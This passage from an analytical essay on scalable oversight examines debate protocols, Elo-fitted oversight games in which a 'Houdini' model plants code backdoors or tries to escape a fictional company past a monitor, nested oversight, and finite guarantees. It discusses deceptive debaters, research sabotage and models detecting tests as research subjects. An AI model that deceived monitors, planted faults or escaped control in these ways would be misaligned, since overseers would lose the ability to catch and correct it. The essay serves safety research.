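- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a fault in a working program, and the Guard reviews the code. The researchers used 225 programs.
- In Wargames, an AI system tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it. A third model narrates and decides the outcome, with 50 games for each pair of models.

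The researchers gave each model an Elo rating, as in chess, for each role in each game. If the Guard's rating is E_G and Houdini's is E_H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

The Guard wins half the time when the ratings are equal, and one game in 11 when its rating is 400 points lower. The researchers then plotted these ratings against each model's general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers.

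The researchers expected each curve to be flat while a model is too weak to play, then slope in a straight line, then flatten again once the model has mastered the game. The curve for a simple counting game had all three parts. For the oversight games, they used a standard statistical criterion that penalises unnecessary parameters to compare a straight line with versions that included one or both flat parts.

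| Game | Guard's rating as general ability rises | Houdini's rating as general ability rises | Oversight success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster than Houdini's | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises slightly | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than guessing, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. In the other games, a Guard that plays at random almost never wins. This difference helps make debate look much the safest.

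Judges became more accurate as they became more capable, although the improvement was small on BoolQ, one of the four data sets. Stronger debaters did not change judges' accuracy, and this result is more informative. Each debater has to defend whichever answer it receives, so greater skill helps the false side as well as the true one. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, however, stronger debaters did improve accuracy.

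In Backdoor Code, greater ability mainly helped Houdini write faults that worked. The Guard was no more likely to miss a working fault written by a stronger model than one written by a weaker model.

### How many steps of oversight?

A developer could have a trusted model oversee a slightly stronger one, which would then oversee the next, instead of supervising a much stronger system directly. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Like iterated amplification, it proceeds in repeated steps, and an early failure can undermine all the later ones.

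Suppose that the final system's general rating is G points above the first Guard's, and that its rating in the game itself is D points above. If a point of general ability adds one point to each role's rating, then n equal steps all succeed with probability

(1 + 10^((D − G + G/n)/400))^(−n).

More steps make each contest easier, because the term G/n shrinks, but the Guard has to win all of them. With G = 500 and D = 300, the formula gives:

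| Steps | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 11% |
| 10 | 3% |

Two steps are best here, though not by much. In this model, the chance that oversight succeeds falls to zero as the steps become smaller and more numerous, because a Guard loses about a quarter of the time even against an opponent of equal general ability.

When the game strongly favours the Guard, the best number of steps is about G × ln(10)/400, which is 2.3 for a gap G of 400 points and 8.6 for 1,500. When it strongly favours Houdini, a single step is best. Engels and colleagues found from their fitted curves that the best number grows with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps, and one step is best again beyond that range. The success rates in the earlier table assume the best number of steps.

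The calculation treats the steps as independent. If a compromised model supervised its successor, the later contests wouldn't be fair, and the true chance of success could be lower than calculated.

### Does it matter what the debaters know?

Young (2026), in *Knowledge Divergence and the Value of Debate for Scalable Oversight*, offers a theoretical answer, with no experiment behind it. Young represents each model's knowledge as a set of directions in a mathematical space and scores an answer by how far it points in a preferred direction. Let K be the best score that the better model can reach alone, and let η measure the useful knowledge that only the other model has. Debate then adds

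√(K² + η²) − K

to the best score. With K = 0.8, debate adds only 0.006 if η is 0.1, but 0.2 if η is 0.6. While η is small, doubling it roughly quadruples the benefit. If the two models have identical knowledge, η is zero and debate adds nothing.

Competition can also prevent models from combining what they know. In Young's example, the combined answer would score 1 and the best answer without cooperation would score 0.8. If each model earns a bonus of more than 0.2 for arguing its own side, both stop cooperating and the score stays at 0.8.

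Kenton, Janzer and colleagues trained one model to play both sides and still found a benefit. This seems to contradict Young's formula, but the two results measure different things. Young assumes that debate finds the best answer the models' combined knowledge allows, and the formula has no term for a judge who makes mistakes. In the training experiment, the critic helped mainly by stopping Alice from exploiting such mistakes. The formula may explain when two debaters can find a better answer together, but not when a critic protects a weak judge.

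### Could anyone extrapolate these results?

To predict how well debate would work with much stronger models, a developer would need to know the functional form of the curve relating debate performance to model capability, and would need enough data points to fit it, including some from models nearly as strong as the ones in question.

| Experiment | Points | Fitted form | Did accuracy fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
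| Arnesen and colleagues | Versions of one model during training | Rising trend | Not in debate |
| Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Up to three turns, two judge strengths | None | Yes without a critic; levelled off with one |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* | Five pairs of models | None | No significant fall |
| Carro and colleagues | Eight AI judges, and people | None | Yes for six AI judges, one significantly |
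| Engels and colleagues, Debate | 13 models | Straight line, with or without flat ends | Not as judges improved |

Only Engels and colleagues give their curves a form that can be extrapolated, and they already extrapolate a long way. The models they tested have general ratings from 1,103 to 1,377, a range of 274 points, so any system 400 points above one of them is also above the strongest, a version of GPT-4o. The quoted success rates are therefore extrapolations, and they assume that no curve levels off, even though every curve eventually does under the researchers' own model.

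Each point is also uncertain. A judge who is right half the time on 20 questions has a standard error of about 11 percentage points for any one pair of models. Combining many pairs reduces this noise, but all the pairs share the same 20, so an unusual set of questions would distort the whole curve. A line that continued and one that flattened just past 1,377 could fit such data equally well.

The training experiment by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues also covers a narrow range, in this case the gap in ability between judge and model. The judge could solve about 67% of the unseen problems itself, and the model it helped to train reached about 75%. It is encouraging that a weaker judge helped to train a stronger model, but the model was only eight points better. Accuracy without a critic rose at first and then fell, so extrapolating from early measurements would have predicted the wrong trend.

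### Questions without known answers

When researchers know the answer to a question, they can catch a judge who is confidently wrong, which nobody could do by reading the debates alone. Failure on such a question is a good reason to distrust debate on harder ones. Success is harder to generalize, because a problem with a checkable answer may also be unusually easy to argue about.

In code, for instance, a critic can name an input on which the program fails, and in the logic puzzles it can point to an example that the proposed rule doesn't fit. Either objection gives the judge something small and specific to check. A research plan may have no single failing example. Barnes and Christiano found that even physics arguments could contain flaws that neither debater could locate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* doesn't test such open-ended tasks, although its authors hope that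 a critic could uncover a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal.

When only the final answer is scored, Alice can also reach the right number through bad reasoning and still count as correct. A judge that spots a flaw in her reasoning may have to solve the whole problem to find out whether her answer is right anyway. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues note that this removes some of debate's theoretical advantage, because the judge was supposed to need only a small local check. They also expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be harder to resist on subjective questions, where no calculation can settle the answer.

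Some tasks may have no fixed answer to compare with, because people don't yet know what they want. For these cases, *Empirical Progress on Debate* proposes a variant of sandwiching in which a person writes down what they want, refines it with an AI system's help, and later judges whether the new version is better. But a manipulated person might also prefer the new version, so researchers would first have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

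## Where the comparison with numerical analysis holds and where it breaks

An engineer who halves the spacing of a grid usually knows from theory how much the error should shrink, and can check afterwards whether it did. Researchers who train AI systems by debate or amplification also use terms such as "convergence" and "stability", but the quantities these terms describe only partly match those in numerical analysis.

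| Numerical analysis | Scalable oversight | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Step size, or number of steps | Training time, capability, cycles of amplification, repeated debates | Well for repeated debates, badly for capability |
| Exact solution | Answers of an ideal process, such as HCH | Well, though the ideal process can be wrong |
| Error | Fraction of questions answered wrongly | Badly if a model can choose its mistakes |
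| Order and constant | Growth of a cost with the size of the question, and the factor in front | Well for cost, not at all for accuracy |
| Conditioning and stability | ρ in debate, λ in the model of amplification | Closely |
| Starting point | The model before oversight training | Plausibly, but nobody has measured it |
| Certificate | The prover's payoff, or her record in repeated debates | Only with a good opponent or a good judge |

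### The matches one by one

The comparison holds for the target of each method, which can itself be wrong. A finer grid brings a computed air pressure closer to the solution of the engineer's equation, but it can't correct the error from leaving the effect of heat out of that equation. Likewise, better training brings debaters closer to an ideal process of human judgement without correcting that process's own mistakes.

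In numerical analysis, conditioning is how strongly a problem's answer reacts to small changes in the data, and stability is how much a method magnifies errors as it runs. Despite its name, ρ-stability is a form of conditioning, since ρ describes an argument before anyone has debated it. Alice can sometimes lower ρ by finding a different argument for the same conclusion, much as an analyst preconditions a system of equations. The factor λ is closer to stability because it describes how errors pass from one cycle to the next.

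For a large class of linear problems, the Lax equivalence theorem guarantees that a method whose individual steps are accurate on fine grids converges exactly when it is stable. Nobody has proved a counterpart for amplification. UK AISI has asked for a related result for arguments in ordinary language, modelled on the "threshold theorems" that show how to make unstable computations stable. It expects most real arguments to have at least one unstable point, such as an opening restatement of the question, where an error would ruin everything that follows. It also suspects that preventing deliberate mistakes takes less stability than preventing accidental ones, but nobody has formalised this.

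Order and constant have clear counterparts in bounds on the resources a protocol uses, such as the O(log n) bits that a judge reads or the factor 2^(3q) in prover-estimator debate. They have no counterparts for accuracy, because no theorem gives a debater's error as a constant times some power of its capability.

The comparison is weaker for errors. A computed pressure that is off by 0.1% usually gives a force that is off by a similar amount, whereas a model that is wrong on 0.1% of questions may be completely wrong on the one that matters. It is harder to judge whether the comparison holds for starting points. Newton's method fails from a bad start, and a model similarly can't learn a rebuttal that it never tries. But Newton's method has tests that certify a good start, and no such test exists for a language model.

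### What carries over

A limit result without constants permits any behaviour at finite size. UK AISI's definition of an asymptotic guarantee has this limitation because it doesn't require a value for R(ε). The argument that natural examples rarely behave as badly as the ones mathematicians construct is only somewhat reassuring, because GMRES also stalled on randomly generated systems, and people understand the training of debaters far less well than they understand GMRES.

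A better reply is that many debate theorems aren't pure limit results. The soundness proof for prover-estimator debate describes a particular estimator, Bob, so readers can calculate how large it has to be. The objection is therefore strongest against claims that training will converge, for which no such proof exists.

Methods with a better asymptotic order may also never outperform the alternatives at usable sizes. The bound for prover-estimator debate fell below the size of the full tree only at about 10³⁹ leaves. However, a large constant can come from the first proof someone finds rather than from the problem itself. Three months after the corrected theorem appeared, Li and colleagues published their protocol for the same arguments, with a much smaller bound. A single new paper can therefore greatly change a crossover point calculated from an upper bound.

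The need for a good starting point also carries over, at least as a warning. Language models are trained on a great deal of honest human argument, so they may start much closer to honest play than a random network would. Whether they start close enough is an empirical question.

Limit results are most useful for ruling methods out. If a discretisation omits a term of the equation, refining the grid brings the solution closer to the wrong answer. Obfuscated arguments ruled out early forms of debate in a similar way. UK AISI took them to show that honesty can be "intractably harder than deception" in some debate games, so training would not converge to approximate honesty. Researchers could conclude that the protocols had to change without measuring a convergence rate.

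Yet a method with a bad limit can be useful before it reaches that limit. In the noisy-data example, the estimate was excellent after 24 steps and worthless in the limit, and in the mathematics experiment, Alice's accuracy without a critic rose before it fell. A bad limit is a reason to reject a method only if somebody will run it that far or won't know when to stop. It is reasonable to assume the second for a system whose failures are hard to see.

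### Where the comparison breaks

Halving the step size h reduces the error without strengthening any opponent, whereas raising a model's capability strengthens the dishonest player as well as the honest one. In the Elo model of oversight, for example, adding 400 points to both the Guard and Houdini does not change the Guard's chance of winning.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues anticipate this by measuring computation "purely relatively". Bob can call on Alice's strategy, so he gains any ability she gains. This is a good reply to the worry that stronger liars will outmatch honest opponents, if a developer has enough compute to run Bob. In the running example with seven levels, the bound on his circuit is about 10¹⁸ gates, before accounting for the length of the question and the hidden constant. Even with enough compute, Bob would only keep the two players evenly matched. The theorem doesn't imply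 that the error shrinks as both players improve, and the human judge doesn't improve with them.

Extrapolation also loses its justification. An engineer who solves a problem on three grids knows the form of the error from Taylor's theorem and uses the three answers only to estimate its constants. Suppose a judge is right 60%, 70% and 75% of the time with debaters of three increasing sizes. If each gain is half the previous one, accuracy will approach 80%. A parabola through the same three points gives 75% at the next size and 70% at the one after. Both curves fit the points exactly, and researchers have no theory of debate for choosing between them. They could discover a law that fills this gap, as they have for some other properties of language models, but a fitted law is still least reliable outside the range of its data.

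Unlike rounding, a model might deliberately place errors where they do the most harm. Numerical analysts can partly address this problem by bounding the largest error instead of the average one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove only an average-case result. They believe that an average-case analysis is necessary, but leave the formal version of that claim as an open question. The protocol of Li and colleagues, however, has a guarantee for each individual question, so a worst-case bound looks attainable for stable arguments if the developer is willing to repeat the debate.

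Numerical analysts can also test a program on hard problems with known answers, by choosing a solution first and then working out which equation it solves. Oversight researchers have no general way to do this for a research plan. UK AISI suggests planting a fault instead. A red team with limited computing power trains bad goals into a model, a second team applies the alignment method without knowing what the first team did, and the researchers measure how much of the bad behaviour survives. This comes close to a problem with a known answer, except that the model might detect the test and behave differently.

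The debate theorems are exact for ideal players, so the error comes from the players and not from stopping too early. This makes Gaussian elimination, the standard direct method for linear equations, a better comparison than a grid. In exact arithmetic it finds the exact solution in a fixed number of operations, so all its error comes from rounding. With the usual row swaps, the worst-case bound on the growth of intermediate values is a factor of 2^(n−1) for n unknowns, or about 6 × 10²⁹ when n is 100. In practice the growth is nearly always modest, and engineers use the method every day.

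The bounds for imperfect debaters may be just as pessimistic. But engineers could learn from experience that elimination behaves well because they can substitute the computed solution back into the equations. Debate would need an equally dependable check before anyone could learn the same way whether it behaves well.

### The dispute over "arguments about the limit"

*AGI safety career advice* (Ngo, 2023) recommended research on scalable oversight, and commenters argued about which regime matters. The main critic, whom another commenter calls Joe, is very probably Joe Collman, who has made the same case elsewhere. He distinguished the claim that debate might work for long enough to help researchers make progress on alignment from the claim that debate could be the basis of a solution. He thought the second claim was fairly clearly false, because nothing in the method ensures that the debaters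 are trying to win.

Someone replied that an AI system trained to use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, might expose deception by another system. The critic answered that the tools would enable the system to expose deception but give it no incentive to do so. He saw no reason to expect the approach to catch every case or to scale.

One reply was that "these are all arguments about the limit", and that they matter only if they apply to systems just smart enough to automate alignment research. Another, probably from Ngo since it answers a question addressed to him, was that an alignment solution only has to align a system that can then solve alignment for its successor: "We need to get to the moon, not to Andromeda." The critic agreed that those systems were the ones that mattered, but he wanted to get there safely, and nobody could tell him when the debate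 schemes would fail. He expected plenty of schemes but a shortage of "principled arguments for their safe application".

Defenders of debate normally cite what happens in the limit, and sceptics ask about real systems, but in this exchange the sceptic predicted failure in the limit. Without a threshold, a developer can learn as little about next year's model from that prediction as from a convergence proof without a rate. The sceptic later asked for an argument about how far one can push debate before it becomes dangerous, which is a request for the missing function N(ε). That is also the stronger position for a decision about deployment, because a developer who doesn't know where the threshold is can't claim to be on the safe side of it.

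In a later exchange with the researchers Rohin Shah and Fabien Roger, included in *All of Joe Collman's Comments + Replies*, Collman explicitly set aside arbitrarily powerful systems and asked whether debate could help to automate alignment research safely. He feared that work on debate would produce something that appears to work but fails catastrophically before it produces something that works. He also doubted that systems too weak to cause a catastrophe could speed up the most important alignment research more than tenfold.

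Roger thought debate was probably adequate for low-stakes uses against schemers slightly smarter than people, if the models don't hold back during training. He expected that if two people much smarter than him debated a technical topic, he would, with enough practice as a judge, do much better than by thinking alone. To check such intuitions, he proposed training AI systems to make research fail in fields similar to alignment and seeing whether the countermeasures hold. This would measure performance in the regime that matters, but only for the kinds of sabotage that the training produced. Shah objected that Collman's argument would count against almost all safety work, including seat belts. They didn't settle this, but Collman suggested that researchers put more effort into finding the most important ways debate could fail.

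UK AISI doesn't rely on limits alone. It expects asymptotic guarantees to be "one piece of an alignment safety case", alongside tests of models' behaviour and evidence from their internals. It argues that experiments on current models may be too weak by themselves, and that full formal verification may be too hard. Combining these kinds of evidence is sensible, but one can't simply replace another. If a theorem leaves R(ε) unknown, adding behavioural tests won't give an error rate unless the tests could have established that rate without the theorem. A theorem with explicit constants contributes more, because we can use it to work out what to measure and how precisely.

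### Reading success from the prover's payoff

For oversight, an a posteriori bound would let a developer measure something after training and deduce how often the model is wrong, without assuming that training went well.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest such a measurement for prover-estimator debate. They write that "one can read off whether training has succeeded" from Alice's expected payoff, because the soundness theorem puts her payoff below a known threshold when she lacks good arguments. But training may not produce the Bob that the theorem assumes.

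Write V for Alice's measured average payoff and β for Bob's shortfall, meaning how much further the best available Bob could reduce it. If the theorem's Bob is among those available, then

fraction of correct answers ≥ ρ^(d+1) × (V − η − β).

This has the same form as the residual bound for linear equations, with ρ^(d+1) in the place of ‖A⁻¹‖. In the running example that factor is about 110. With V = 0.0088 and η = 0.00018, the guaranteed accuracy depends on β as follows:

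| Bob's shortfall β | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.00018 | 93% |
| 0.001 | 84% |
| 0.004 | 51% |
| 0.009 | None |

With 20 levels the factor is about 229,000, so a shortfall of less than five millionths removes the guarantee entirely.

Suppose a gullible Bob gives probability 1 to whatever Alice answers and to every subclaim she needs. Alice can then answer every question wrongly, collect the initial reward of 0.0091, and say "about right" in every round. Her payoff is exactly what an honest Alice earns against an honest Bob.

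The payoff is still useful for detecting failure. At the approximate equilibrium in the theorem, with ε = 0.02, Alice must earn between about 0.0085 and 0.0094. If she earns less, either training has missed the equilibrium or she too often lacks a suitable argument. If she earns more, Bob isn't playing well enough. A payoff inside the range is compatible with both success and the gullible Bob, so confirming success also requires an upper limit on β.

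Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that she always learns against a Bob who is close to his best response. This should reduce β, but developers would still need a way to measure it. Freezing Alice and training a new Bob against her gives only a lower bound on β. On very small problems with known answers, developers could compare the trained Bob with the one in the proof. They would then face the extrapolation problem again, because a small shortfall on those problems may not imply a small one on hard questions.

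### A certificate with a program as the opponent

The protocol of Li and colleagues suggests a way to avoid β. Bob's random choices in that protocol require no knowledge of the subject, so an ordinary computer program could replace him, and the developer would not have to trust a second trained model.

In the running example, each run catches a false answer with probability at least 1/61. If Alice survives k runs, the chance that a false answer would have done so is at most

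(1 − 1/61)^k.

Every 140 runs divide the bound by ten. In numerical analysis terms, the bound has order 1 and rate 0.984, and it holds from the first run, so there is no pre-asymptotic regime. The number of runs is a refinement parameter because increasing it lowers a dishonest Alice's chance of success without lowering an honest Alice's, provided that the judge is always right.

The judge is the weak point. If people misjudge 2% of the small final questions at random, an honest Alice wins all 280 runs less than 1% of the time. Allowing her a few losses doesn't easily solve this, because a lying Alice might lose only 1.6% of runs even with a perfect judge. A majority vote of five people would reduce the 2% error rate to about 1 in 13,000 if their errors were independent, and an honest Alice would then win all 280 runs 98% of the time. But voting wouldn't remove errors that people share, and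 with 20 levels the judge would have to be far more reliable.

### How cryptographers moved to finite statements

Cryptographers once relied mainly on asymptotic definitions of security. In the classic definition, a scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time is polynomial in n has a negligible chance of success, where n is a security parameter such as the key length. "Negligible" means eventually smaller than 1 divided by any polynomial in n, as n grows. A success probability of 2^(−n/1000) is negligible by this definition, yet it is about 92% when n = 128, so the definition doesn't help anyone choose a key length.

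In the 1990s Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and others developed concrete security, which replaces the limit with numbers. A typical statement is that an attacker who runs for at most t steps and sees at most q encrypted blocks succeeds with probability at most ε. One standard term in such bounds is about q²/2^(b+1), where b is the number of bits in a block. With 64-bit blocks, this term reaches one half after 2³² blocks, or about 34 gigabytes, so the user should change keys long before then. After the same number of 128-bit blocks, it is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰.

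Proofs in this style also include an explicit loss factor. Suppose a proof converts any attack on a scheme into a solution of a hard problem, but with a success probability 2³⁰ times smaller. If nobody can solve the hard problem with probability above 2⁻⁶⁰, attacks on the scheme succeed with probability at most 2⁻³⁰. With a loss factor of 2⁶⁰, the bound would be 1, which guarantees nothing. The factor ρ^(d+1) weakens the payoff certificate in the same way.

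Debate theory has already moved some way in this direction. The soundness theorem is stated in terms of the size of Bob's circuit, the depth, the width and the tolerance, and it holds at every size once someone fills in the constant. But debate needs a real Bob who can play, whereas a cryptographic proof describes a solver for the hard problem that nobody has to build, because the aim is to show that the attack can't exist.

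Cryptographers can also lengthen the key, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key while barely affecting the honest user. Making debaters more capable doesn't provide such an advantage, but repeating debates and adding random checks can. In both fields, the numbers depend on assumptions that new discoveries can overturn. Cryptography's assumptions are about the best attack on a published algorithm that anyone can study, while debate's are about what a particular trained model knows and what a particular group of judges gets wrong.

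### What a finite guarantee would have to state

Naming the relevant quantities isn't enough if the constants stay hidden. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies N agents, including people, who exchange messages until their estimates of M objectives differ by at most ε, with a total failure probability of at most δ. D is the number of possible states in a task. The upper bound on the number of messages is

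O(MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)),

and in the worst case any method needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits. With two agents, five objectives and ε = δ = 0.05, the second term of the upper bound is about 2.6 billion messages. The lower bound is about 86 bits. Both figures ignore unknown constant factors. The formulas are good evidence about which quantities drive the cost, and Nayebi uses them to argue for short lists of objectives, but they don't tell a developer whether a conversation of a million messages is enough.

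For a system trained by debate, a usable guarantee would need at least the following:

- The exact system, including its weights, its tools and memory, and the computation it may use for each answer.
- The questions it covers, and whether the error bound applies to each question or only to an average. Nayebi finds that limited samples from a large space systematically miss rare, high-loss cases, and recommends concentrating oversight on safety-critical parts of the space.
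- The permitted error rate, the probability that the guarantee itself fails, and the number of bad answers that would cause unacceptable harm.
- The depth and width of the arguments and an upper limit on ρ, with a rule for answers that have no sufficiently stable argument.
- The number of debates and human judgements that the developer actually used, with every constant written out.
- An upper limit on how much either player could still gain by switching strategy, and the evidence for it. A protocol in which a simple program can play Bob needs no such limit for him.
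- The judges' error rate on the questions that debates produce, with random and shared errors separated.
- The conditions under which the guarantee lapses, such as a change to the weights, a new kind of task or a fixed number of decisions without retraining.

A developer can already specify or count most of these. The exceptions are the limit on the players' remaining gains and the rate of shared errors among judges, for which current methods mostly give lower bounds.
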